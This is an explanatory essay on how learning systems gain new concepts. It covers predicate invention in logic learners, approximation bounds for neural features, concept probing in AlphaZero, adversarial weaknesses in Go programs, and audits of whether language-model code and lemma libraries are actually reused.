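Cropper and Morel call invention "necessary" if the permitted rules contain no solution without it, so it is necessary here by their definition. But replacing *grandparent* with its definition gives a rule with three parent conditions, which only the length limit had ruled out. Stahl notes in *On the Utility of Predicate Invention in Inductive Logic Programming* that most predicates invented under such limits are therefore unnecessary in the strict logical sense.

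*Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (2025) describes a learner that invents a predicate for two-step links in a network. The target concept is that A links to B, B links to C, and C's score is above some threshold. The paper calls this concept "simply inexpressible" without the invented predicate, but also gives it as a single rule with three conditions and no invented predicate. The concept is therefore inexpressible only under that learner's restrictions.

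### Names that nobody can eliminate

A different kind of example is a map of one-way streets, where one town is *reachable* from another if some sequence of streets leads there. Two rules define it:

reachable(A, B) ← street(A, B)
reachable(A, C) ← street(A, B), reachable(B, C).

Repeatedly replacing *reachable* in the second rule with its definition gives rules for routes of two streets, three streets, and so on without end.

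No finite set of rules whose conditions mention only streets can define which towns are reachable from each other. Suppose the longest rule has k conditions, and the only route between two towns has k + 1 streets. A rule that concludes the second town is reachable from the first relies on at most k of those streets. Closing one of the others makes the town unreachable, but the rule's conditions still hold. The rules therefore either fail to cover the long route or wrongly conclude that the town is still reachable after the closure.

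First-order logic, which adds "or", "not", "some" and "every", cannot define reachability from streets either. The proof uses the compactness theorem, by which a set of statements can all be true together if every finite subset of them can. Suppose a formula R(a, b) meant that b is reachable from a. Consider the set containing R(a, b) and, for every length n, the statement that no route of n streets leads from a to b. Any finite subset is true on a map where the shortest route from a to b is long enough. By compactness, the whole set is then true on some map, where R(a, b) holds although no route exists, so R(a, b) cannot define reachability.

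If *reachable* is the target, its name is already in the examples, so the learner needs recursion but no new symbol. Invention becomes necessary when recursion on the target itself is not enough. For example, suppose the target relates two different towns that are each reachable from the other, and the learner tries to define it using only streets and the target, with at most k conditions per rule. On a ring of more than k one-way streets, the first pair it derives can depend on at most k streets and nothing else. Closing one of the other streets breaks the ring, so the two towns are no longer reachable from each other, but the rule still derives the pair. To define the target correctly, the learner has to invent *reachable* or something equivalent.

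Stahl gives an arithmetical example from a 1991 report by C. X. Ling. A learner that has only zero, the operation of adding 1, and examples of multiplication cannot define multiplication without inventing addition. With addition, it can define (x + 1) × y as x × y plus y. Addition is also defined recursively, with (x + 1) + y being one more than x + y. Stahl concludes that when the rules have few or no restrictions, any necessary invented predicate must be recursive.

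Reversing a list is a less clear case. Stahl considers a language in which every variable in a rule's conditions must also appear in its conclusion. A learner then needs an auxiliary predicate that moves items one at a time onto a second list, so that [a, b] leaves first [a] and then [b, a]. But Stahl notes that a definition without an auxiliary exists if rules can use extra variables. One such definition handles [a, b, c] as follows:

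- It reverses [b, c] to get [c, b] and sets c aside, leaving [b].
- It reverses [b], which leaves it unchanged, and puts a in front to get [a, b].
- It reverses this to get [b, a] and puts c in front to get [c, b, a].

Each step reverses a shorter list, so the definition can refer to itself throughout. The auxiliary predicate is needed only because of the restriction on variables.

Stahl also proves that a task that fails in a language whose rules cannot build new objects, such as longer lists or larger numbers, will still fail however many predicates are invented. With a fixed set of people, for example, a learner can define ancestors with one rule for each possible number of generations. Those rules may fail for a family with a longer line of descent, in which case the learner needs recursion.

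### Kleene's theorem

A 1952 result by the logician Stephen Kleene suggests that new predicates can do much more. It concerns theories that no finite list of axioms in their original vocabulary can capture. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, is one of these, because its principle of induction stands for infinitely many axioms. Zach explains in *Finite Axiomatizability of Theories in the Predicate Calculus Using Additional Predicate Symbols* that almost any theory has a finite list of axioms if the list can use new predicates. A program must be able to list the theory's statements one by one, and if the theory's language can state that two things are identical, the theory must also be true only in infinite domains.

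In the proof, the new predicates describe a simple arithmetic in which each formula of the old language has a code number. One predicate picks out the true formulas, and another picks out the formulas in the theory. An axiom states that every formula in the theory is true. The definition of truth is recursive, since the truth of "P and Q" depends on the truth of P and of Q.

Adding new predicates can give a finite description of a theory that previously took infinitely many axioms. Urquhart (2008), in *Finite axiomatisation*, describes the new theory as a conservative extension, which means that it proves nothing new in the old vocabulary. *On a question of Krajewski's* (2017) reports that the general result uses at least one new predicate with two or more arguments, and that William Craig and Robert Vaught found a theory for which one-place predicates are not enough.

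In *Predicate Invention in ILP*, Stahl applies the theorem to learning by treating the set of all true examples, which may be infinite, as the theory. If a program can list them, a finite set of formulas with suitable new predicates implies them all. But Kleene's construction is not a practical learning method, and it adds predicates whether or not the theory needs them. Stahl also shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a learner's existing vocabulary is sufficient. Finally, the guarantee is for full first-order logic, whereas inductive logic programming uses more restricted rules.

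### Metagol and its templates

Early systems relied on rough tests for when to invent a predicate. According to Stahl, MENDEL invented one when its rules grew too long, and kept it only if further learning made its definition recursive. SIERES could invent an endless chain of new predicates. *Turning 30* (2020) reports that popular systems left out predicate invention, and that interest returned with *meta-interpretive learning*, the method used in the Metagol system.

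Metagol's user supplies templates called *metarules*, such as

P(A, B) ← Q(A, C), R(C, B),

where P, Q and R are blanks for predicates. Suppose the target f removes the first four items of a list, and the background knowledge contains only *tail*, which removes one. *Inductive general game playing* (2019) explains that Metagol tries to prove each example, as an ordinary logic program would, but can also use a template whose conclusion matches what it is trying to prove. It records how it filled the blanks and can reuse the resulting rule later in the proof.

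Filling both Q and R with *tail* removes only two items. Metagol can instead put a new symbol, *inv*, in both blanks, and then use the template again to define *inv*. Cropper and Morel give the result:

f(A, B) ← inv(A, C), inv(C, B)
inv(A, B) ← tail(A, C), tail(C, B).

This invented predicate abbreviates two uses of *tail*. A template can also repeat a blank, as in P(A, B) ← Q(A, C), P(C, B), which gives recursion. Replacing P with *reachable* and Q with *street* gives the second rule for *reachable*.

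*Logical reduction of metarules* (2019) gives an upper bound on the number of programs Metagol might have to consider. With p predicates, k templates of m conditions each, and n rules in the program, it is

(k × pᵐ⁺¹)ⁿ.

Each template has at most m + 1 blanks, and each blank has p choices. For example, ten predicates and one template with two conditions give 1,000 rules, or a billion programs of three rules. Ten more predicates raise this to about 500 billion. But if one of the new predicates shortens the solution to two rules, the number of programs falls to 64 million. *Playgol* (2019) describes a learner that exploits this tradeoff by setting itself practice tasks and saving the solutions as new predicates.

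Metagol cannot learn a program that its templates don't fit. Cropper and Morel's POPPI removes the need for templates by learning from failed programs. If a program implies a false example, so does every more general program, and POPPI rules them all out. It also works out how many arguments an invented predicate needs. But the user still sets the maximum size of a program. In Cropper and Morel's experiments, the maximum was three rules, each with up to five conditions and six variables. The maximum number of invented predicates is one less than the number of rules.

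### Language models as inventors, and a machine taught arithmetic

More recent systems use language models to propose predicates. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) added this step to Aleph, a learner that cannot invent predicates, and tested it on nine types of poker hand. They disguised each hand as a train with five cars so that the models could not draw on their knowledge of poker. When asked, a model identified the data as a well-known puzzle about trains.

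Aleph alone learned none of the nine concepts, though it learned six when each card had a fixed position. With predicates from seven language models, it succeeded in 58 percent of trials on average. The success rate rose to 73 percent when the models criticised their own proposals, and to 80 percent when Prolog, a logic programming language, ran the proposals on examples and returned the results. Without predicates saved from earlier concepts, the success rate was 67 percent. Saved predicates helped most with straight flushes, which combine two earlier concepts, but slightly reduced success on ordinary flushes.

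The invented predicates that Yu and colleagues print are not recursive. A pair requires two different cards of the same rank, but Aleph's background knowledge could not express that two cards were different. The language model added Prolog's test for inequality, and to define a straight it also used addition, comparison and negation. The models therefore expanded what Aleph could express by supplying primitives from outside its vocabulary. Yu and colleagues did not test Aleph with these primitives but no language model, so the results don't separate the value of the new primitives from the models' skill in combining them.

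The researchers also knew the correct definitions in advance. In science, a predicate that fits the examples may still not correspond to anything real. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) treats predicate invention by language models as a research programme rather than a completed result.

A learner can also find recursion without a template made for it. *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (Magiera, Wiebel-Herboth and Jäkel, 2026) describes a system that starts with no predicates, four simple formats for facts and one format for rules. Each rule has two conditions, which can include the predicate being defined. The machine learned to pick out parts of a pair, then the order of the numbers, and eventually the four operations of arithmetic. It adds by moving one unit at a time from the second number to the first, so (2, 3) becomes (3, 2),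 then (4, 1), then (5, 0).

The rule format has four positions for variables, with three choices for each, so every choice of two predicates allows 81 arrangements. There are 9,801 possible rules with ten known predicates plus the target, and 408,321 with 70 known predicates plus the target. Several of the later searches tested around 100,000 candidates, which is manageable because the machine looks for only one rule at a time. Choosing five rules at once from the set of 9,801 would give about 9 × 10¹⁹ combinations.

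People made this possible by dividing arithmetic into small steps and supplying true and false examples of every intermediate predicate. The machine therefore invented no predicates by Cropper and Morel's definition. Magiera and colleagues acknowledge that the curriculum shifts much of the hard work from the learner to the teacher.

### What the designer supplied

A learner's rule format is one of its primitives, along with its starting vocabulary. If the format allows new symbols and lets a rule use its own conclusion as a condition, then for a learner that starts with *street* and ends with *reachable*, both rules for *reachable* were among its possible programs before it saw any examples. Fodor's argument therefore still applies to the language as a whole, even though the learner seems to have gone beyond its starting vocabulary.

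Without recursion in the format, the learner could still invent any number of predicates, but they would all be abbreviations, so it could never define reachability. With recursion but no new symbols, it could define *reachable* as a target but not the relation between towns that are reachable from each other. The extra power requires both recursion and the ability to invent symbols, and the designer provides both.

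A learner can extend its templates to some degree. CIA, another early system that Stahl reviews, turned its learned rules into templates for later searches, although a person had to approve and name each new predicate. Unrestricted Prolog is already a universal language, so new predicates and templates cannot expand what it can express. Designers restrict it because, as Stahl notes, learning in the unrestricted language is infeasible. Much of what predicate invention adds is expressive power that those restrictions removed.

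## Learned features in neural networks and in AlphaZero

A logic learner can invent predicates only if its designer allows new symbols in its rules. The designer of a neural network similarly chooses whether training can change the features themselves or only how the model combines them.

In a *fixed-feature model*, the designer chooses n functions of the input x, called h₁ to hₙ, and the output is

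f(x) = c₁h₁(x) + c₂h₂(x) + … + cₙhₙ(x).

Training adjusts only the numbers c₁ to cₙ. For example, a model of house prices might have three features: area, age, and area times age. If prices jump for houses over 50 years old, no choice of the three numbers reproduces the jump.

A network with one layer of n trained units computes

f(x) = c₀ + c₁φ(a₁·x + b₁) + … + cₙφ(aₙ·x + bₙ).

Here φ is a fixed S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and each aₖ·x is a weighted sum of the inputs. Training also adjusts the weights aₖ and bₖ, which determine which combination of inputs a unit responds to and where its output rises. One unit could therefore learn to switch on when the input for age reaches 50.

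### Barron's bounds

Both kinds of model can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, given enough suitable terms, but they differ in how many terms they need. Barron (1993) worked out this difference for one class of functions in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*. Each function in the class is a sum of waves, possibly infinitely many. Multiplying each wave's size by its frequency and adding the results gives a number C, which is small for functions that vary gently.

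For any such function, some network with n trained units has an average squared error of at most (2C)²/n. But for any n fixed features, the class contains a function on which the squared error is at least a constant times (C/d)² × n^(−2/d), where d is the number of inputs.

With 20 inputs and a million terms, the error, ignoring constant factors, is 10⁻⁶ for trained units and 10^(−0.6), or about 0.25, for fixed features. Reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many trained units or 10¹⁰ times as many fixed features.

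Barron derives the rate for trained units using random sampling. Each function in the class is close to an average of a very large number of units, and an average of n units drawn at random from these has a squared error proportional to 1/n. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of respondents and hardly at all on the size of the country. But the right units to draw from depend on the function, so nobody can choose them before knowing what the model has to learn.

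The bound for fixed features comes from counting waves. Waves with different whole-number frequencies are *orthogonal*, meaning the product of any two averages to zero. Combinations of n fixed features can reproduce at most n orthogonal waves' worth of variation. Across 2n waves, that is at most half of each on average, so the squared error on at least one wave is at least half that wave's squared size. With 20 inputs, there are about 3.1 million waves whose frequencies along the 20 axes add up to 8 or less. A million fixed features must therefore leave an error this large on at least one of these fairly gentle waves.

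Because of the constants in the bounds, the proven gap is much smaller than the comparison of 10⁻⁶ with 0.25 suggests. The constant in Barron's final formula is so small that, for a million terms, the formula does not prove any advantage for trained units. Counting the waves directly shows that the worst squared error with a million fixed features is at least about 10⁻⁴ × C², which is 25 times the upper bound for trained units. Each trained unit has 22 adjustable numbers, but even matching that total with 22 million fixed features would leave a worst squared error about 13 times that bound.

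C can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, in which case the network may also need exponentially many trained units. The theorem also proves only that a good network exists. Barron notes that nobody knew of a training method that provably finds one in a reasonable time for this class of functions.

### Wide networks that barely change their features

A network can have trainable features and still behave almost like a fixed-feature model. Suppose its n units start with random weights and the designer divides the sum of their outputs by √n, a common choice that keeps the initial output at a moderate size. If training changes every unit's output by a small amount δ in the same direction, the network's output changes by n × δ/√n, or √n × δ. To change the network's output by 1, each unit therefore has to change by only 1/√n, which is one part in a thousand for a network with a million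 units.

When the weights move so little, the change in the output is nearly a straight-line function of the changes in the weights:

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + (change in w₁) × g₁(x) + (change in w₂) × g₂(x) + …

Here f₀ is the network before training, and gⱼ(x) is how fast its output initially changes with weight wⱼ. The random starting weights determine every gⱼ, so the network is a fixed-feature model with one feature for each weight. Researchers call this *lazy training*, or the neural tangent kernel regime.

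The approximation requires a network that is very wide relative to the amount of data, random starting weights of ordinary size, small training steps, and the division by √n. If the designer divides by n instead, each unit has to change by about 1 to change the output by 1, so the features must change substantially. The choice of scale can therefore determine whether a network learns new features, even though the network can express the same functions either way.

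### Parity functions

Parity functions show how much a network loses if its features stay fixed. Suppose the input is 100 bits, and the answer is +1 if an even number of five particular bits are 1, and −1 otherwise. The learner is not given the positions of those five bits.

Five trained units are enough to express any such function. Each unit sums the five relevant bits. The first switches on when the sum reaches 1, the second when it reaches 2, and so on, and each unit reverses the sign of the answer when it switches on.

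There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five bits from 100, and each gives a different parity function. If all inputs are equally likely, these functions are orthogonal, so the argument about waves applies. Barron notes that when the inputs are bits, the waves are themselves parity functions. The total variation that n fixed features can capture across all 75 million functions is at most that of n functions. A lazily trained network with 100 inputs and 10,000 units has about 1.02 million weights, and therefore the same number of fixed features. Averaged over all choices of the five bits, its squared error is at least 98.6 percent of the error from always answering 0.

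More data or training time can't improve this figure, because it holds for the best possible combination of the features. It assumes that the inputs are evenly distributed, that the features don't depend on which bits matter, and that the error is averaged over all possible choices of the five bits. A designer who knew the five bits could supply their parity as a single fixed feature.

Training may not find the five units that can express the function. When inputs are evenly distributed, no group of four or fewer bits is correlated with the answer. Training therefore has almost no signal to follow until it has found all five bits, so it in effect has to search among 75 million sets of five.

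Amit Daniely and Eran Malach proved in 2020 that for certain other distributions of inputs, gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer does learn parities of a few bits, while efficient fixed-feature methods fail. The distribution matters because it can make the relevant bits correlate with the answer. If each bit is 1 a quarter of the time, for instance, each of the five relevant bits has a correlation of about 0.05 with the answer, and the other 95 have none. With 10,000 examples, chance correlations are typically about 0.01, so the relevant bits stand out. Training can then strengthen the weights on those bits and build features from them.

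The difficulty also depends on the learner's primitives. A program that can solve equations in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, can treat each example as an equation and solve them all together. It can usually identify the five bits from slightly more than 100 error-free examples, even when inputs are evenly distributed. A network trained by small adjustments to its weights doesn't have this equation-solving operation, although it can represent the answer.

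### What DeepMind gave AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, and reached a superhuman level in all three. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe the chess version that they studied. Its designers supplied the following:

| Component | Form in chess |
|---|---|
| Rules | Legal moves and the conditions for a win or draw |
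| Board encoding | 119 grids of 8 by 8 numbers, showing the pieces in the last eight positions, repetitions, castling rights, whose turn it is and move counts |
| Network | 20 main layers built from 3-by-3 filters, followed by separate outputs for the expected result and the probability of each move |
| Tree search | A procedure that explores possible continuations, with 800 simulations for each move in training |

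AlphaZero's network started with random weights and had no human games to learn from. During self-play, the search used the network to suggest moves and evaluate the positions they led to. Because the search looked ahead, it usually chose slightly better moves than the network would have alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle continued for a million training steps.

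This process builds on its own outputs. Each layer builds its features from those of the previous layer, and the improved network helps generate the games it learns from next. But the board encoding, the number of layers and the search procedure stayed the same throughout.

### Human chess concepts in the network

McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero's features corresponded to concepts that human players use. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. A simple concept has the value 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. More complex ones came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with a hand-written evaluation function that scores factors such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers also wrote 116 concepts themselves.

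They took positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each main layer of AlphaZero produced for each position. For every concept, layer and saved stage of training, they then fitted a *probe*, a weighted sum of these numbers that predicts the concept's value. The method favoured probes that used only a few of the numbers. If a simple probe works on positions it was not fitted to, the layer must contain the information in an easily usable form.

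The researchers measured a probe's accuracy by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For Stockfish's total score, r² was very low early in training, but by 64,000 steps it exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Many other concepts started to become predictable around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run from a new random start gave similar results.

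Probes for whether the opponent was threatening checkmate became more accurate with each layer. The network had therefore learned to look at least one move ahead on its own, even though AlphaZero has a separate search for looking ahead. Probes for threats in general and for the difference in pieces were most accurate in early layers, then became much less accurate. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these as intermediate results, which it later discards or stores in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover.

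A probe might succeed because the concept is already easy to read from the board, or because 16,384 numbers are enough to fit almost anything. The researchers checked for the first possibility by fitting probes directly to the board encoding, and for the second by trying to predict random numbers from the layers. Many concepts were easier to predict from the trained network than from the board.

Each layer of AlphaZero's network is computed from the board encoding, so no layer contains information that the encoding lacks. Training made implicit information accessible, as it did with a person's generation in the family-tree network. Learned features resemble DreamCoder's library functions in this respect.

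The probes could not recover some concepts, including several about pawns. This may be because the researchers preferred probes with few inputs, and information about pawns is often spread over many squares. Even a successful probe shows only a correlation. The network may compute something that usually accompanies the concept, or may contain the concept without using it to choose moves. Because the researchers had to specify each concept in advance, the probes could not reveal concepts that no human had thought of.

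### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero without naming them first. They represented each concept as a list of weights on the numbers in one layer, like a probe. To find the weights, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it had explored and rejected. They looked for the simplest weights that scored positions in the chosen line higher than the corresponding positions in the rejected ones, or consistently lower if the plan was to avoid something.

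The researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured concepts the program had learned late in training. Many of the candidate concepts were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them in two ways.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each candidate concept, the researchers collected example positions, trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, the "student", to copy the final version's moves in some of them, and tested it on the rest. A useful concept should help the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games does. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

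The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In the last main layer, the AlphaZero positions varied in 8,269 independent directions and the human positions in 7,857. In the raw board encoding, the figures were 728 and 730, so the extra variety was not simply due to more varied boards. The researchers kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than directions from human games, regardless of how many directions were used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts.

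This indirect test shows only that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games when both pass through AlphaZero's network, so a human player may still have had the idea at some point.

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all leading grandmasters, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

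The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of puzzles, with the players anonymous:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Overall, correct answers rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. All four players improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. The final puzzles differed from the first ones and may have been easier. Schut and colleagues describe no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's continuations, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this type of puzzle. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), they write that the results "suggest an improvement".

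In one position, most players would continue attacking the enemy king with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which is slower but keeps the advantage. The grandmasters described some of its ideas as new or "not natural". Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combined familiar ones, such as gaining space and making pieces more active, in ways that break the usual rules of thumb. For example, AlphaZero put less weight on keeping material than people do.

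AlphaZero did not start with human chess knowledge as its vocabulary, so that knowledge did not limit what it could learn. It also did not face the limit that EURISKO faced with simulated physics, because the rules of chess define the whole subject. A program that can play out any legal game has access to all the relevant evidence, but it may not play the games that would provide the evidence it needs, as Go programs of the same type have shown.

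### Cyclic groups in Go

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A *cyclic group* forms a closed ring around other stones. Strong Go programs sometimes fail to detect that such a group is in danger until it is too late to save it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that one of its authors learned to exploit this weakness without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs. It also describes an adversary (a program trained to find an opponent's weaknesses) that could beat the leading open-source program, KataGo, even when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per move. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a network with tree search and learns by self-play.

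*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three possible remedies. The first was to add training examples. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small fraction of KataGo's self-play games from positions with cyclic groups. The retrained networks defended well against the original adversary, but new adversaries exploited other versions of the same weakness. One won 56 percent of its games against a network from May 2024, even when that network used 65,536 steps of search per move.

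The second remedy was to repeat the process. Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the adversary, for nine rounds. In each round, 18 percent of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary. The final KataGo network beat all the earlier adversaries almost every time. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the network, beat it in 81 percent of games at 512 steps of search. This adversary also exploited a cyclic group.

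The third was to change the architecture. KataGo's network, like AlphaZero's, uses small filters that each cover only a few neighbouring points, which might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly, but the program had the same weakness.

The missing concept is easy to express in a short recursive program. Two stones belong to the same group if a chain of neighbouring stones connects them, which is reachability again. The program can find the group and count the empty points around it, whether the group forms a line or a ring. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot do this for boards of every size, but a large enough network could do it for one board size. According to Tseng and colleagues, human amateurs easily learn to deal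 with cyclic groups, and the differences between the versions that defeated the retrained networks are minor to a human player.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program that always plays an opponent that shares its blind spot is unlikely to create positions that would expose it. AIXI with a dogmatic prior has a similar problem, because its own choices keep it from discovering that the prior is wrong.

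But a lack of examples can't fully explain the failures, because the retrained networks saw many cyclic groups and still failed on new versions. Their features were good enough for the versions in their training games, and once they had learned to win those games, there was little error left to drive learning of the general concept. The problem seems to be more a limit of search than of expression, in that training settled on narrow features when the networks could have represented broader ones. Training an equally strong Go network without self-play would help show how much of the problem comes from self-play and how much from the way networks learn from examples.

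## Code libraries written by language models

A neural network stores what it learns in its weights, where people can't easily read or edit it. A language model can also write down a useful function, a proved lemma or a set of instructions. A surrounding program can save this text and show it to the model later, without changing any weights.

Most such systems follow the same loop. The model attempts a task and writes code that might be useful again, with a name and a short description, and the surrounding program stores it. For each new task, the program looks for stored entries that resemble it and adds them to the model's prompt. The model can call, copy or ignore them.

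Voyager, which Guanzhi Wang and colleagues built in 2023, was an early agent of this kind. It played the video game Minecraft by having a language model write short programs for tasks such as making a tool. It saved the programs that worked and retrieved them for later tasks.

### Proposing functions and extracting them

DreamCoder adds a function only if the function compresses solutions the system has already found. A language model can propose a function after a single task, because it was trained on a great deal of code and can predict what programmers tend to reuse. This takes much less computation than comparing trillions of refactorings. But the prediction is based on other people's programs, and the basic loop never tests whether the function will shorten a later solution.

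Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025), in *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH*, describe LILO, a 2023 system by Gabriel Grand and colleagues, as an extension of DreamCoder in which a language model proposes candidate programs alongside the usual search. A symbolic tool then extracts the code that the solutions share into new functions, which the language model names and describes. Sesterhenn and colleagues also report that Li and Ellis (2024) got significantly better results than LILO by training a language model further on the task and sampling from it repeatedly.

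As with DreamCoder, a library of Python functions can help only by making search easier, and only if the model uses the stored functions.

### How often two systems reused their libraries

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system that turns proofs in ordinary English into formal proofs that the program Isabelle can check. The system's prover splits a proof into steps, requests lemmas that might help, and writes the formal proof with lemmas retrieved from a library in its prompt. Its evolver tries to prove the requested lemmas and to rework old lemmas into more useful ones. The evolver can build on its own earlier results, so the library has closure. The paper attributes higher pass rates on miniF2F, a set of competition-level mathematics problems, to the growing library.

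The TroVE system answers mathematics questions by writing Python programs. It makes 15 attempts at each question. Five don't use its library of functions, five define a new helper function, and five use functions already in the library. TroVE then chooses the most common answer.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether either system reused what it had stored. LEGO-Prover had learned over 20,000 lemmas. Its developers had released logs of the final, successful attempts at 495 problems across four runs. Only 1,233 lemmas, about 6 percent, appeared in the prompts for these attempts. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. The researchers also searched for names alone, in case the prover had reworded the lemmas, and found six that appeared in two solutions and none that appeared in more.

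These logs could miss other benefits, such as the evolver reusing lemmas or the prover learning from them as examples. The researchers therefore gave each problem its own library, so that nothing learned on one problem could help with another. They tested this version on 12 problems, with 50 attempts at each, and ran the experiment twice. It solved only one problem fewer than the original. Where only the original succeeded, the only stored lemmas it might have used were very simple, such as the fact that a² is never negative.

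Berlot-Attwell and colleagues think LEGO-Prover's real advantage is self-correction. When Isabelle rejects a lemma, the system records it as a request, and the evolver tries again. This helps with the current problem even if no other problem needs the lemma.

The researchers had to rerun TroVE to get logs. After 3,201 questions, its libraries contained 15 functions, all from three of the seven subjects. Only two were reused in correct solutions, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

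The researchers then removed the option of using the library but kept the number of attempts at 15. Eight attempts ignored the library and seven defined a helper function. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tried, and the increase was statistically significant in two. In number theory, it rose from 25.8 to 29.0 percent. The original version did slightly better in geometry, but its geometry library contained no functions, only lines that load existing Python packages.

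The counts of reuse are convincing, but the ablations are small. They cover two systems, each on one dataset, and the LEGO-Prover test had only 12 problems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that a shared library has less chance to help when so few problems share it.

They also warn that the datasets may offer little to reuse. After reviewing the MATH dataset used for TroVE, they tentatively concluded that its questions are too varied and that standard Python packages already provide the functions the questions have in common. For example, the mathematics package SymPy already has a prime test. The audit therefore leaves open whether LEGO-Prover or TroVE could build a reusable library from more suitable problems.

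### Comparisons at equal cost

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested LEGO-Prover again with three newer models. This time, no lemma appeared word for word in two successful proofs. The researchers also measured looser copying by counting how much of a lemma they would have to delete or replace before it matched part of a proof. Lemmas that the prover had retrieved were closer to its proofs than those it had not, so it did make some use of them. But the difference disappeared when the researchers looked for lemmas that resembled at least two proofs. The lemmas seem to have been too specific to help with more than one problem.

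LEGO-Prover also costs more to run. Each attempt took about six times as much computation as an attempt by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system with no library, and about 14 times as much with the model o3-mini. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Model and share of the test set | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
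| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

The library appears to help the two stronger models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, when they are given the same number of attempts with and without it. At equal cost, the advantage shrinks to less than a percentage point for GPT-4o and reverses for o3-mini. The results for both models are noisy because the researchers could afford to test them only on small parts of the dataset.

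A library might need time to become useful, so the researchers also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove more attempts, to match the cost of a full LEGO-Prover run. Draft-Sketch-Prove performed as well as or better than LEGO-Prover throughout with both GPT-4o models. The researchers could not afford to match the full cost with o3-mini.

Sesterhenn and colleagues found the same problem with TroVE. In the original comparison, TroVE scored 20 percent on MATH and a version with no library scored 12 percent. When they gave the version with no library the same 15 attempts per question as TroVE, it reached 24 percent, while TroVE reached 22 percent in their rerun. They then corrected an error in how TroVE chose its final answer, which raised its accuracy to 25 percent. The one-point difference was not statistically significant.

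Their main experiments used a small model from 2023 on the same dataset as the audit, so they provide little evidence about stronger models or problems with more in common. But they show that a library's benefit can't be measured by comparing systems that make different numbers of attempts.

### Libraries that merge and discard entries

More recent systems manage their libraries more actively. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (Xu, Sordoni and colleagues, 2026) introduced EvoLib, which starts with an empty library and never sees the correct answers. It scores its own solutions, for example by writing test cases for its programs or taking a majority vote. It then stores "skills", which are functions or worked parts of a problem, and "insights", which are short pieces of advice. One insight, for a simulated robot with two grippers, is to pick up two objects before moving to another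 room.

EvoLib compares each new entry with the most similar one in the library. If the language model judges that the two do the same job, it merges them into one entry, which is usually more general. On 148 difficult programming tasks, this *consolidation* kept the library below 2,000 entries after 5,000 rounds. Without it, the library grew to more than 4,000 entries and the system solved fewer tasks, especially with a large computing budget.

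EvoLib also records how well an entry works on later tasks. It compares the average score of solutions written with the entry in the prompt to the average without it, and takes the logarithm of the ratio. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.4, the entry gets ln 2, or about 0.69. EvoLib averages these values over many tasks and retrieves entries with high averages more often. This resembles compressing future tasks, except that EvoLib waits for later tasks to arrive instead of predicting them.

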